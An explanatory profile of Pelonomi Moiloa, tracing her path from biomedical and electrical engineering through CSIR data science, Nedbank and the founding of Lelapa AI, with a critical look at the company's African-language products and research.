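# Pelonomi Moiloa: from engineering and data science to leading Lelapa AI

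## Who is Pelonomi Moiloa, and how did an engineer become a data scientist?

Pelonomi Moiloa is a South African engineer and data scientist who runs Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company that builds language technology for African languages. She co-founded it in 2022 with Jade Abbott and others, and its software transcribes and translates languages such as isiZulu and Sesotho. This work is part of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that handles human language. Much of NLP now relies on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and so can produce or analyse language. isiZulu has millions of speakers, but it is called a low-resource language because it has little digital text or recorded speech.

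Moiloa's first two degrees are in biomedical and electrical engineering. Her master's research was on images of brain cells, and she then spent almost four years at a bank. Most of the public information about those years comes from her interviews and from short speaker biographies. Some of the biographies share whole sentences, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Two engineering degrees

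In *Why AI struggles with African languages*, Moiloa told the podcast host Tosin Sulaiman (2026) that she was in grade 11, the second-last year of South African school, and weighing science, medicine and engineering when a visitor came to her girls' school. The visitor described biomedical engineering as a merger of electrical engineering and medicine, and said its graduates make artificial organs and limbs as well as imaging machines. Moiloa's reaction was "I want to make a cyborg." Another podcast summary, iAfrikan's *Scholar To CEO*, gives the same starting point and adds that the potential of AI in biomedicine gradually became her main interest.

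Moiloa enrolled at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg in 2011, according to iAfrica, and took a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering. The degree covered anatomy, transport phenomena (how fluids, heat and dissolved substances move through the body) and biomedical signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat. She then studied electrical engineering at the same university, concentrating on networks, software development and systems management. Her training in signals and software was probably the most useful for data science, since data scientists also spend much of their time finding patterns in noisy measurements.

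iAfrica says she began her studies in 2011 but gives no year for either degree. Koba (2024), in *South Africa's Pelonomi Moiloa Builds AI Tools for Africa*, gives 2015 for the electrical engineering degree and no date for the biomedical one. The two accounts are compatible and together place both degrees within about five years, though each date comes from only one source. Both sources say she finished her master's degree in 2019.

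### The vacation programme at the CSIR

Moiloa took her first machine-learning courses through DSIDE, a student programme of the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's national research organisation. The podcast transcript spells the name "Decide". DSIDE and the CSIR both expand the acronym as Data Science for Impact and Decision Enablement, but other versions exist. Vukosi Marivate, who led a data science team at the CSIR, wrote "Insight" for "Impact" in vima.co.za's *Training future Data Scientists* (2018), and SAnews, the government's news service, used "Decision Enhancement" in *Data science project to address service delivery problems*.

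Machine learning software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. To find reports of crime among social media posts, for example, a programmer could write a list of telltale words, but a word like "hijacked" also appears in complaints about meetings. Alternatively, people could label a few thousand posts as crime reports or not, and a learning algorithm could work out which combinations of words separate the two groups.

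DSIDE recruited students during their university vacations, for four weeks in June and July and eight more in December and January. The Department of Science and Technology was the main funder. Marivate describes about 50 students working in teams of two or three. Each team had a topic, a mentor and access to a partner organisation that had supplied the problem and the data. Teams spent the first month exploring the data and finding out whether the question was answerable, and the other two modelling. They could produce a trained model, a dashboard or a set of findings that a decision-maker could use, and were not expected to deliver market-ready software. The programme also included workshops on machine learning and managing code, and the season ended with a public exhibition.

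Moiloa remembers applying in her third year, which would normally be 2013 for a student who entered in 2011, but Marivate dates the programme from 2014. She may have applied late in 2013 for the first intake, or she may be off by a year. The safer date is 2014, since iAfrica and Koba both describe her as a CSIR data science intern from 2014 to 2016. If those internships were all DSIDE vacations, they would not have interrupted her electrical engineering degree.

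One research paper came out of this period. In 2016 Marivate and Moiloa published "Catching crime: Detection of public safety incidents using social media" at a South African conference on pattern recognition and robotics. Marivate files it under NLP in vima.co.za's *Publications*. It belonged to a larger CSIR effort, which DSIDE's *Project Siphon* sets out. South Africans leave many crimes unreported and the official statistics came out only once a year, so the team went looking for incidents in public posts. Their software:

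- collected posts from Twitter and Facebook, largely from community law-enforcement forums and from users who often wrote about crime;
- cleaned the text, standardising informal spellings and removing links and special characters;
- turned the street addresses in the posts into coordinates and plotted the incidents on a map, with daily and weekly counts.

Moiloa is not among the four students on the project's 2015/2016 team, so her exact share of the work is unclear. Still, her earliest known publication, which appeared six years before Lelapa AI existed, is about language. Her co-author is now on the company's leadership team, according to Lelapa AI's *The Team Building the Future of Resource-Efficient AI*. His CSIR group also helped organise the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine-learning gathering that first met in Johannesburg in 2017, as he notes in vima.co.za's *Research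 @CSIR*.

### Neural networks, first dismissed and then adopted

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on. Training changes the weights slightly with each example to reduce the error. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

When Moiloa was planning a master's degree, she considered deep learning and ruled it out. She told Sulaiman that she had thought, "nobody's doing it. It doesn't actually work." A year later she enrolled for a master's degree based on deep neural networks. She explains the change only by saying that she was following her curiosity.

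iAfrica has her enrolling in 2016, so the dismissal probably belongs to 2015 or thereabouts. As a description of the field it was already out of date, or about to be. In June 2016 Apthorpe, Riordan and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Neuron Detection in Calcium Imaging Data Using Convolutional Networks*, reported near-human accuracy and superhuman speed on the very kind of image she was about to study. What she describes is better read as how deep learning looked to an engineering student in Johannesburg. She did pick well the second time: deep learning took off in imaging first and reached language later, as she points out herself.

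### The master's project in Sendai

Moiloa studied for the master's in biomedical engineering on a scholarship at Tohoku University in Sendai, Japan, according to ITWeb's *Pelonomi Moiloa*. The lectures turned out to be mostly in Japanese. iAfrica gives the topic as automated segmentation of neural calcium fluorescence images using recurrent convolutional neural networks.

When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. Researchers put an indicator molecule into the cells that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film the tissue through a microscope. *Fast, Simple Calcium Imaging Segmentation with Fully Convolutional Networks* (Klibisz, Rose and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as a series of images showing fluorescence over time. An active cell brightens and then fades. One film can follow thousands of neurons at once.

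The film gives only the brightness of pixels. Segmentation means deciding whether each pixel belongs to a neuron and, if so, which one. A researcher can then average the brightness inside each neuron's outline, frame by frame, to get a curve showing when that neuron was active. Drawing the outlines by hand takes a long time and rules out experiments that need the signals while the animal is still doing something.

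A convolutional network is well suited to a single frame. It slides small filters, say three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each filter's nine weights stay the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a bright round edge responds to it anywhere in the frame. A unit connected to every pixel of a 512-by-512 frame would need 262,144 weights instead of nine, and a network with fewer weights can usually learn from fewer labelled examples. Later layers combine the responses of earlier ones, building from edges to blobs to something the size and shape of a cell, and the last layer gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a neuron.

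In a single frame, though, a quiet neuron is nearly invisible, and two overlapping cells can look like one blob. The overlapping cells flash at different moments, so they can be distinguished over time. A recurrent network uses this by carrying a memory from frame to frame. If *x*ₜ is what the convolutional layers found in frame *t*, the network computes its new memory as *h*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁), with the same function *f* at every step. A faint smudge in frame 500 can then count as a neuron because the same spot flashed in frame 120. However, the network has to process the frames in order, and such memories tend to fade over long sequences.

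Other groups handled time differently. Klibisz and colleagues averaged each film into one still image and ran a convolutional network on that. This is simple and fast, but it weakens the signal from cells that seldom fire. A neuron that lights up in 10 frames out of 1,000 appears in the average at one-hundredth of its flash's brightness. Soltanian-Zadeh, Sahingur and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and robust active neuron segmentation in two-photon calcium imaging*, kept the timing by treating time as a third dimension, so their filters slid through time as well as across the picture. A recurrent design like Moiloa's also keeps the timing, because it processes the frames in order.

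No thesis or paper from the project appears to be publicly available, so the recordings she used, the way she joined the two kinds of network and the accuracy she reached are unknown. iAfrica is the only source for the specific topic. ITWeb and Lelapa AI's *The TEAM* mention only "a deep learning application for neurophysiology", the study of how the nervous system functions. Moiloa describes the work as image processing for "a low resource medical problem", presumably meaning that there were few labelled films to learn from. If so, she dealt with a shortage of training data in microscopy before she worked on the same problem in African languages.

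### Data science at Nedbank

Back in South Africa, Moiloa worked at Nedbank, one of the country's five largest banks, from April 2019 to December 2022. She also made the 200 Young South Africans list in 2019. iAfrica describes her as a data science team lead for the whole period, while Koba calls her a "data scientist and team leader", so she may have been promoted during that time. Her team developed machine-learning systems and "productionalised" them, which means turning a model that works on a researcher's saved data into one that runs reliably on live data every day.

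The projects served the bank's risk, human resources and marketing departments. iAfrica lists online and credit card fraud detection, adverse-media monitoring and social media analysis, but nobody has described the human resources work in detail.

Fraud detection is a standard use of machine learning. A model learns from the amounts, times and places of past payments that the bank knows were fraudulent or honest, then scores new ones. Because fraud is rare, most alerts can be false. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it would flag 90 of the 100 frauds and 999 honest payments, so about eleven in twelve alerts would be false. Much of the work is therefore deciding how suspicious a payment must look before the bank blocks a card.

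In adverse-media monitoring, banks search the news for reports that connect their customers with crimes such as corruption or money laundering. This is a language problem because the software has to find names in text, then determine whether the person in the article is the customer or a namesake and whether the article reports wrongdoing. The task is similar to looking for crimes in tweets. Moiloa's later move into NLP therefore seems less abrupt than her job titles suggest, since she had worked with text at the CSIR and her team did so again at Nedbank. None of her published biographies gives results for the bank's systems, so outsiders can't judge the quality of this work, as with the master's project.

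### The Ungovernable, Code Kamoso and the scholarship trust

While at Nedbank, Moiloa also worked with The Ungovernable NPC, a Johannesburg non-profit company that iAfrica describes as an experimental community space. Through it she runs Code Kamoso, a coding academy for teenage girls. iAfrica credits her with founding the non-profit, Koba calls her its director, and Lelapa AI and ITWeb call her co-director in nearly identical biographies that must share an origin. Co-director is the best-supported title because her own company, Lelapa AI, uses it.

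The organisation also keeps a community garden of vegetables and medicinal plants. This looks like the garden at 12 Park Lane that the design scholar Robyn Cook studied in *Agonistic Public Things*. That garden is on the grounds of a derelict colonial-era house between the Johannesburg districts of Parktown and Hillbrow, and its gardeners have no running water or electricity and are often locked out. Cook traces the collective's name to the African National Congress's 1984 call to "render this country ungovernable", and to the street committees, people's parks and clean-up campaigns that Black communities organised for themselves in those years.

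Moiloa is also a trustee of the Ruth First Jeppe Memorial Trust. This is presumably the girls' scholarship fund left unnamed in later biographies from the Skoll Foundation and the Japanese development agency JICA, which prepared its *Pelonomi Moiloa* for the TICAD 9 conference on African development. Both list her as a current trustee of the fund and a director of a community non-profit, so she seems to have kept both roles after leaving the bank to run a company.

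## How did she come to co-found a company for African languages?

Moiloa credits two experiences from her student years in Japan with leading her to co-found Lelapa AI, attending a machine-learning gathering on a trip home and living in a country whose language she couldn't speak. Both came years before the company, though, and her co-founder Jade Abbott influenced the decision to start with languages at least as much as they did.

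### The first Deep Learning Indaba

The first Indaba (Zulu for "gathering") ran from 10 to 15 September 2017. Moiloa flew in from Sendai, and has said the week helped persuade her to return to South Africa. *Strengthening African Machine Learning* (Mohamed, 2017), the organisers' account, reports almost 300 participants from 22 African countries, out of almost 750 applicants. Some accounts give a figure of 600, but this is probably the attendance for 2018, since *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent* reports more than 300 people in the first year and double that in the second.

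The organisers had looked at the papers accepted in 2016 by NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. More than 1,000 authors worked at American institutions and none at an African one, and the African count for the previous ten years was also zero. Mohamed acknowledged that these figures left out Africans working abroad, whom an African employer might hope to bring back.

The programme consisted of lectures, coding practicals and 157 posters of participants' own research. Vukosi Marivate and Benjamin Rosman, two of the eight organisers, later founded Lelapa AI with Moiloa. Mohamed worried that students would leave thinking good careers existed only overseas, and planned a bigger careers fair with more kinds of employer. Large banks were already well represented, and Moiloa joined a bank in 2019.

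It is unclear how much the Indaba changed her plans. She finished her degree before moving back, and she told Sulaiman that she had gone to Japan only for the master's "and then I would go home". The Indaba may have strengthened an intention to return that she already had.

### Living in Japan without Japanese

Moiloa had expected her course to be in English. Two weeks before it began, the university told her it would be in Japanese. She supposes this was because she was the only English speaker in the class. She followed the lectures as well as she could from the pictures and what she already knew. She couldn't read her gas and electricity bills and had to find people to tell her how to pay them. When she hit her head in a skiing accident and tried to explain this at a hospital, the staff X-rayed her neck. Her Japanese colleagues, meanwhile, couldn't read the English papers that would have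 helped their research.

Her difficulties ended when she went home, but she argues that many Africans face similar ones permanently in their own countries, because institutions there operate in a single language, often a colonial one. The comparison is imperfect. She was an exception at the hospital in Sendai, which served most of its patients in their own language, while most South Africans speak a language other than English at home. But many South Africans learn some English at school, and she arrived in Japan with no Japanese.

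Moiloa says about 8% of South Africans speak English at home. *Cultural Dynamics in South Africa* (Stats SA, 2025) gives a similar figure of 8.7% for the 2022 census, the same as in 1996. isiZulu is the most common home language, at 24.4%. Moiloa concludes that 90% of people must learn a new language or manage with whatever English they have, but the census data don't support that. The census recorded the language each person speaks most often in the household. A nurse who speaks Setswana to her children and English all day at work counts as a Setswana speaker, however good her English is. Stats SA points out that people generally use other languages at work and elsewhere. The share of people who would struggle in an English-speaking clinic must be smaller than 90%, but these figures don't show how much smaller.

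The same census analysis contains some better evidence for her concern. English speakers have consistently been the most likely to go from grade 9 to finishing school, and from there to a bachelor's degree, although the gaps are narrowing. Language can't be the whole explanation, because home language is closely tied to race in South Africa. English is the main home language of 41.1% of white people and 1.2% of black Africans, and the two groups also differ in wealth and schooling.

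### Jade Abbott and Masakhane

Abbott had spent about ten years building AI systems for banks, charities and start-ups. "I grew up without being able to speak our own languages," she said in TechCabal's *Lelapa AI’s Jade Abbott is building AI that speaks African languages*. In 2018 she wanted to learn isiZulu but could find no software to help her. Moiloa told this story in an ITWeb interview, which also appears as NGO Pulse's *AI-driven Vulavula to champion African languages* (2023). Abbott concluded that nobody was researching how machines could understand the continent's languages, and that the job was too big for one person, so she started Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers working on NLP for African languages.

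"Nobody" is an exaggeration, since some posters at the 2017 Indaba were about analysing and translating local languages. But Mohamed describes African machine learning at the time as often confined to isolated pockets, and a network was a sensible remedy. Moiloa calls Abbott the network's founder. Lelapa AI says Abbott and Marivate co-founded it, which is probably the fairer description.

Since most of these are low-resource languages, the network had to start by making its own data. Moiloa described one of its methods to Sulaiman:

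1. Organisers bring a community together, give people prompts about their lives and get them talking.
2. Someone transcribes the conversation. The recording and the transcript together can train transcription software.
3. Someone translates the transcript. The two texts together can train translation software.

One conversation therefore yields two kinds of training data on subjects the speakers care about. But a person has to transcribe and translate every minute of it.

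Masakhane also gave the company a pool of people to hire from. Bonaventure Dossou, a lead researcher at Lelapa AI, said in *Interview with Bonaventure Dossou* that most of the team had known each other for years through communities like Masakhane.

### Six founders

NGO Pulse, Lelapa AI and Brown CS's *George Konidaris Cofounds Lelapa AI To Develop Homegrown African AI* all name the same six founders.

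| Founder | What they brought |
|---|---|
| Pelonomi Moiloa | Experience of leading a bank's data science team and putting models into daily use |
| Jade Abbott | About ten years of building AI in industry; co-founder of Masakhane |
| Vukosi Marivate | A chair in data science at the University of Pretoria; co-founder of the Indaba and Masakhane |
| Benjamin Rosman | A professorship at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), where he directs the robotics and AI lab; co-founder of the Indaba |
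| Pravesh Ranchod | Joint leadership of the same Wits lab; founder of two earlier software companies |
| George Konidaris | A robotics lab at Brown University in the United States; co-founder of Realtime Robotics, which makes processors for planning robots' movements |

Six is the better-supported number of co-founders, though the Sunday Times' *AI start-up will help give Africa a digital identity and voice* (2024) calls Rosman one of eight without listing the others.

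Other accounts name fewer founders, most likely because the two women ran the company while the other four kept their university posts. Launch Base Africa's *Four Startups, One Lead Investor* credits only Moiloa and Abbott, and JICA calls Moiloa "the founder". Moiloa has been chief executive since the launch. Abbott began as chief operating officer, still had that title after the 2023 Indaba, and is now chief technology officer. According to TechCabal, she oversees the engineers and researchers, works closely on finding and curating data, and has found giving up writing code herself the hardest part of the job. Of the academics, Lelapa AI now lists Rosman as chief scientist, Marivate as CIO and Konidaris as an adviser.

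The founders came from a fairly small circle. Five of the six had studied, taught or done research at Wits, and Marivate had written the 2016 crime-detection paper with Moiloa. Three of them, Rosman, Ranchod and Konidaris, were known mainly for robotics, so a language company was not the obvious result. Abbott argued that overcoming the language barrier would open the way to every other use of AI in Africa. Moiloa gave ITWeb a more practical reason, which was that the team already had a "very strong base and experience" in language. She still said the company hoped to improve agriculture, education, healthcare and energy, starting with language.

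### From the decision to the launch

Moiloa recalls that she and her co-founders decided to start Lelapa and focus on NLP two or three months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so they decided around September, while she was still working at Nedbank. Lelapa launched publicly in February 2023. Brown CS treats the launch as the founding, but 2022 is the better date. The timing was lucky, because many more people had heard of language models by the launch.

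She had also had enough of the bank. "I got told that things were impossible one too many times," she told the Sunday Times. She had been back in South Africa for almost four years when she co-founded the company, and Koba places her Nedbank job in Johannesburg, though WIRED's 2023 report on the company can leave the impression that she gave up a job overseas to start it.

Most sources put the first funding at $2.5 million. Briter's *Mozilla Corporation*, an entry in a database of start-up investments, dates the round to 2 February 2023. The company's own profile on a recruitment site, OfferZen's *About Lelapa AI*, gives $2.7 million. The extra $200,000 might be a late investment or just a different way of counting, and nobody has explained it. The investors included:

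- Mozilla Ventures, the investment arm of the organisation behind the Firefox browser;
- Atlantica Ventures, a Lagos firm that invests in African start-ups;
- Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google.

### The case for the company

*Lelapa* means home in the Sotho and Tswana languages, according to The Star's *African tech startups take aim at AI ‘colonialism’* (2023), and the founders wanted the company to be a home for African researchers. Moiloa told ITWeb that many Africans with PhDs had gone abroad to study and stayed there because few employers at home could use their skills. Some of the founders had themselves faced the choice of whether to return. Marivate went back to South Africa after a PhD in the United States, and Rosman after one in Scotland, while Konidaris built his career in America. The newsletter The Batch, summarising WIRED's report in *Repatriating Talent*, reports that over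 74% of foreign-born students who earn an AI doctorate in the United States remain there. That figure covers all nationalities, so it is only a rough guide to what Africans do.

By 2026, according to Moiloa, all but one of the employees were African, they came from eight countries, and many still lived on the continent and worked remotely. This is better evidence that the company keeps people in Africa than that it brings them back, since she does not say how many returned. She says researchers are harder to keep than engineers because they want to do their PhDs at famous universities elsewhere. Dossou was a doctoral student at McGill University in Canada while working as a lead researcher for the company.

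Pay is another difficulty. In *Building resource-efficient AI solutions from Africa to the world*, Lelapa AI promises researchers a home without "compromising the kind of remuneration warranted" by their skills, but Moiloa says the company can't match salaries at Google or Apple. She relies on people accepting less to do work that matters to their communities.

The founders also thought that solving local problems required people who knew the place. Konidaris told Brown CS that Western researchers "parachuting in" without understanding the context "have always failed". Moiloa made the more defensible claim that outsiders often fail and quite often do harm.

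The technical part of the plan was to build small models. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the training text. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, therefore needs about a hundredth of the computing. That suits a company with little data and expensive access to computers. Moiloa acknowledges that the approach began out of necessity. "We make do with what we have," she told the Sunday Times. A small model tends to contain less information and handle fewer kinds of task, but that matters less to a business that only wants its calls transcribed.

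The doubt at the launch was about how much capital the company could raise and where its revenue would come from. Its first round of $2.5 million was ordinary for an African AI start-up. The four more recent AI rounds that Launch Base Africa describes ranged from $1 million to $3.7 million. But Konidaris's robotics company had raised over $60 million by 2023. Lelapa AI had 20 permanent staff by September 2024. Spread over that many people for two years, $2.5 million comes to $62,500 per person per year before any spending on computing, so the company needed paying customers early.

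Lelapa AI planned to find customers among companies that deal with the public by phone or text, such as banks. Moiloa told ITWeb that isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sesotho, Setswana and Afrikaans would reach up to 80% of South Africans. In the 2022 census, 67% of people had one of these five as their home language, or 76% with English included, so her figure was somewhat high unless she was counting second languages. She has since estimated that businesses miss out on $300 billion in revenue because they can't talk to customers in local languages, citing unnamed studies in which translation and other local adaptation raised revenue by up to 40%. Even if the estimate is right, Lelapa AI's clients are the ones who might earn that money, and the company would still have to persuade them to spend some of it on its products.

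## What has Lelapa AI built and sold under her leadership?

Lelapa AI's main product is Vulavula, a language service it sells to businesses that transcribes African languages and translates them into English. The company has also released InkubaLM, a small language model, and Esethu, a licence for speech data. Outsiders can judge this research fairly well, but they can hardly judge Vulavula because the company has published much less about it.

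*Vulavula* means "to talk" in Xitsonga. In the March 2023 interview that NGO Pulse reposted, Moiloa expected to start selling it within two months, mainly in isiZulu. She listed its features as recognising African names, converting between speech and text, and translating. A beta version came out that year, according to Innovators Under 35's *Jade Abbott*. By 2026 the company was concentrating on call centres, mostly in telecoms and financial services.

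### One call through Vulavula

If a bank's customer and call-centre agent speak isiZulu but the bank's software works only in English, the bank can't search or analyse the recording of their call, as Moiloa told Mzekandaba (2026) in *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth*.

The product page Lelapa AI's *Vulavula Live* has a sample call. The customer says, "Sawubona, ngifuna ukubuza nge-statement yami, i-debit order yenzeke kabili this month." This is a greeting and a question about a bank statement, because a debit order went off twice. The software then works in stages:

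1. It turns the audio into text and gives each segment a confidence score, so that staff know which parts to check.
2. It translates the text into English.
3. It passes the English text to the bank's existing systems, where a supervisor can search for every call about a double payment.
4. In the live version, it also looks for a relevant help article while the customer is still on the line. In the sample it suggests the procedure for duplicate debit orders.

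Mistakes accumulate with each step. If the software transcribed 90% of sentences correctly and translated 90% of those correctly, only 81% would come out right. A mistake in the word *kabili* ("twice") would lose the whole complaint.

Vulavula Sync processes calls after they end. Vulavula Live works during the call and is available only to selected businesses so far. Developers get 100 free requests a month, according to Lelapa AI's documentation, *Vulavula*. Large customers can run the software on their own servers, which should appeal to banks that can't send recordings abroad, since Moiloa says most computing power for rent is outside Africa.

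Lelapa AI's sales argument is largely about checking calls. The company says businesses review about 3% of their calls for quality on average and could potentially review all of them, although an automatic review would miss whatever the software got wrong. It also tells customers they would have less need to hire large multilingual teams, so some of the savings could come from cutting jobs that speakers of African languages now hold.

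### Why isiZulu is hard for software

Much of the difficulty comes from code-switching, which means moving between languages within a conversation or sentence. Moiloa told Sulaiman that her team had found eight languages in one episode of a prime-time South African soap opera.

Lelapa AI labels the customer's sentence in the sample call as isiZulu, but it contains the English phrases "statement", "debit order" and "this month". Some of the switches between languages happen inside a word. For example, *nge-statement* attaches a Zulu prefix meaning "about" to an English noun. A system that identified the language of each sentence and then chose a Zulu or an English transcriber would do badly here with either one.

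Lelapa AI advertises "100%" coverage of code-switching on its sales page, *Multilingual Voice AI for Your Call Centre*. Moiloa's more cautious account from March 2026 is easier to believe. She called code-switching the problem her team was working on "right now" and said they were "almost there".

isiZulu is also agglutinative, meaning that it builds long words out of many small parts. The podcast transcript gives Moiloa's example as "Ndiyafunda", but that is the isiXhosa form. The isiZulu is *ngiyafunda*, with the same *ngi-* as in *ngifuna* ("I want") in the sample call. It is a complete sentence, "I am learning":

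| Part | Function |
|---|---|
| *ngi-* | I |
| *-ya-* | marks the present tense |
| *-fund-* | learn |
| *-a* | the usual ending of the verb |

Changing *ngi-* to *ba-* gives *bayafunda*, "they are learning". Speakers can also add an object, as in *ngiyasifunda*, "I am learning it", where "it" could be isiZulu. Suppose, for illustration, that a verb takes one of 10 subject prefixes, one of 4 tense markers, and either one of 10 object markers or none. It then has 10 × 4 × 11 = 440 forms, most of which will be rare even in a large collection of text.

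Moiloa explains that an English model can split text at the spaces, which doesn't work when one word is a sentence. This is a simplification, since most modern models also split words into smaller pieces. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in the training text. On mostly English text, it tends to produce useful pieces like "learn" and "ing", but it may cut *ngiyafunda* at points unrelated to its grammar. This makes it harder for the model to learn that *ngiyafunda* and *bayafunda* share a verb.

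Spelling is another problem. The two o's in "Pelonomi" stand for different sounds, but the spelling doesn't show this. Moiloa says she only realised it last year, when a date pointed it out.

Long words also affect how researchers measure transcription. The usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If the software writes *uyafunda* ("she is learning") for *ngiyafunda*, the whole word counts as wrong even though most of the letters are right. Lelapa AI used this measure for its isiZulu and Sesotho transcription and also paid native-speaking linguists to check the output, according to its *Model Card Lelapa X ASR isiZulu and seSotho* (2024).

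### InkubaLM, a small language model

Lelapa AI released the language model InkubaLM in August 2024. It covers isiZulu, isiXhosa, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, plus English and French because many Africans mix them with local languages. Its name refers to the dung beetle, which can move 250 times its own weight.

UrbanGeekz's *South African Founder Launches Groundbreaking African AI Language Platform* (2024) wrongly called InkubaLM a large language model. InkubaLM has 0.42 billion weights and can run on a laptop. Meta's LLaMA 3-8B, which was fairly small for its time, has about 19 times as many. Releasing InkubaLM was therefore consistent with Abbott's statement at the company's launch that Lelapa AI wasn't interested in large language models.

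The details come from *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024). Moiloa is the eighth of the paper's 11 authors. The team trained the model from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and reports that 1.9 billion were African. But the figures for the five African languages add up to about 2.5 billion, so there is a mistake in the count. isiZulu, the company's main commercial language, supplied only 173 million tokens, and isiXhosa 63 million. Training took 16 days on eight graphics processors, with computing credits from Microsoft.

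The team compared InkubaLM with six open models that had between 1 and 8 billion weights. None of the models saw worked examples first.

| Test (average score) | InkubaLM | LLaMA 3-8B | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative or neutral text, three languages | 30.9 | 27.2 | 34.9 (MobiLlama-1B) | about 33 |
| Translation from English | 8.2 | 3.8 | 9.8 (lola_v1) | near 0 |
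| Translation into English | 6.8 | 17.1 | 17.1 (LLaMA 3-8B) | near 0 |
| AfriMMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 26.2 | 28.1 | 30.3 (Gemma-7B) | about 25 |
| AfriXNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 33.5 | 37.7 | 41.5 (BLOOMZ-7B) | about 33 |

The translation scores are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the wording matches a human translation.

InkubaLM is competitive with much larger models on some results, as Tonja and colleagues say, but mainly because the larger models also did badly. On AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU, it did roughly as well as guessing. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), by a separate team, reports the same. In its tests, InkubaLM scored 33.2 on AfriXNLI in isiZulu and 33.7 in Ewe, a West African language outside the five it was built for. If it had learned to do the task in isiZulu, it should have scored higher in isiZulu than in Ewe.

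The model had two successes. It scored highest of the seven at judging sentiment in Swahili, with 42.5, although it scored lowest in Hausa. It also scored 21 for translating English into isiZulu, where the runner-up scored 9.7. Without isiZulu, its average for translating out of English would be under 5. The same table gives two rival models identical scores in four of the five languages, which looks like a copying error, so the translation comparison may be unreliable.

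In *InkubaLM*, a company blog post with the same name as the paper, Shikwambane (2024) writes that the model beats LLaMA 3-8B on AfriXNLI, but the paper's table shows LLaMA ahead by four points. An earlier draft may have had different numbers, since some other researchers repeat the result that favours InkubaLM.

The paper presents InkubaLM as a base for research and warns that it may produce inaccurate or biased text, or switch to another language. Developers would normally fine-tune it before use by training it further on examples of one task. Good outside evidence shows that this works for small models. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with only 125 million weights, built for South Africa's eleven official written languages. Before fine-tuning, the model scored zero at turning structured data into isiXhosa sentences. Afterward it scored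 20.7, compared with 8.9 for Aya, a model about a hundred times larger, but it remained weak at general reasoning.

Stefan Strydom made a version of InkubaLM with 40 million weights, under a tenth of the original, and came second with it in a contest described in Lelapa AI's *Africa's First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*. He cut the vocabulary and the number of layers, and used shared embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. InkubaLM has 61,788 tokens with 2,048 numbers each, so a table of its embeddings has about 127 million weights. The model's total size implies that it has two such tables, one for input and one for output, which together account for about 60% of its weights. Using one table for both and shortening it therefore removes many of the weights.

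### Data without scraping, and the Esethu licence

Moiloa told Sulaiman that scraping the internet was "just not an option" for African languages. Many of the cultures are mainly oral, colonial governments suppressed the languages, and European archives hold records that African states can't use. She argues that carefully chosen data also makes better models. In an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Vukosi Marivate wrote that the company works online and offline with linguists and communities, who gather and label data and point out uses that could cause problems.

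InkubaLM doesn't fit this account very well. Its team combined datasets that other people had posted on public sites. Lelapa AI may not have done the scraping, but much of the text came from the web, and Lombard and colleagues describe the collection as based on public web text and news. When they cleaned it for their own model, they kept only 27% of the words, compared with 88% for WURA, another collection of African web text and news. This supports Moiloa's argument for careful curation but reflects poorly on her own company's dataset.

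The company came closer to her description with a set of isiXhosa recordings. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) counted only about 61 hours of public isiXhosa speech for transcription research. Moiloa is one of the 15 authors, with colleagues from Lelapa AI and the transcription company Way With Words. The team paid eight native speakers to read articles from *Vuk'uzenzele*, a government magazine, and collected ten hours of recordings.

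They then fine-tuned an open speech model from Meta on part of the recordings. Its word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%, and its character error rate from 6.6% to 5.2%. The gap between the two measures is expected in a language with long words. The improvement is useful but uncertain, because the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people. The speakers also read aloud, and the team asked them to say numbers in isiXhosa when they slipped into English, so the recordings are more consistent than calls to a bank will be.

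The team released the recordings under the Esethu licence, which treats users differently:

- Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes, if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms.
- African businesses need a commercial licence but pay no fee.
- Other businesses need a commercial licence and pay for it. All the proceeds go towards new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages.

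A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. As worded, the first test might include a foreign company's African subsidiary.

The case for the licence is that fully open data mostly benefits whoever has the most computers and money, while a paywall would shut out African developers too. An earlier project had collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but held them back because no existing licence would benefit the people who made them. Esethu gives such projects a way to publish. But the fees only help if foreign companies pay them, and those companies could instead use other data or ignore the terms.

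Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions don't support this. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost, enough to buy about 0.1 hours of speech, and grows by 20% a quarter. Over a year that adds 3 × (0.1 + 0.12 + 0.144 + 0.173), or about 1.6 hours. Even if income also rose with the size of the dataset, the total would stay below 12 hours.

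### Customers and competitors in 2026

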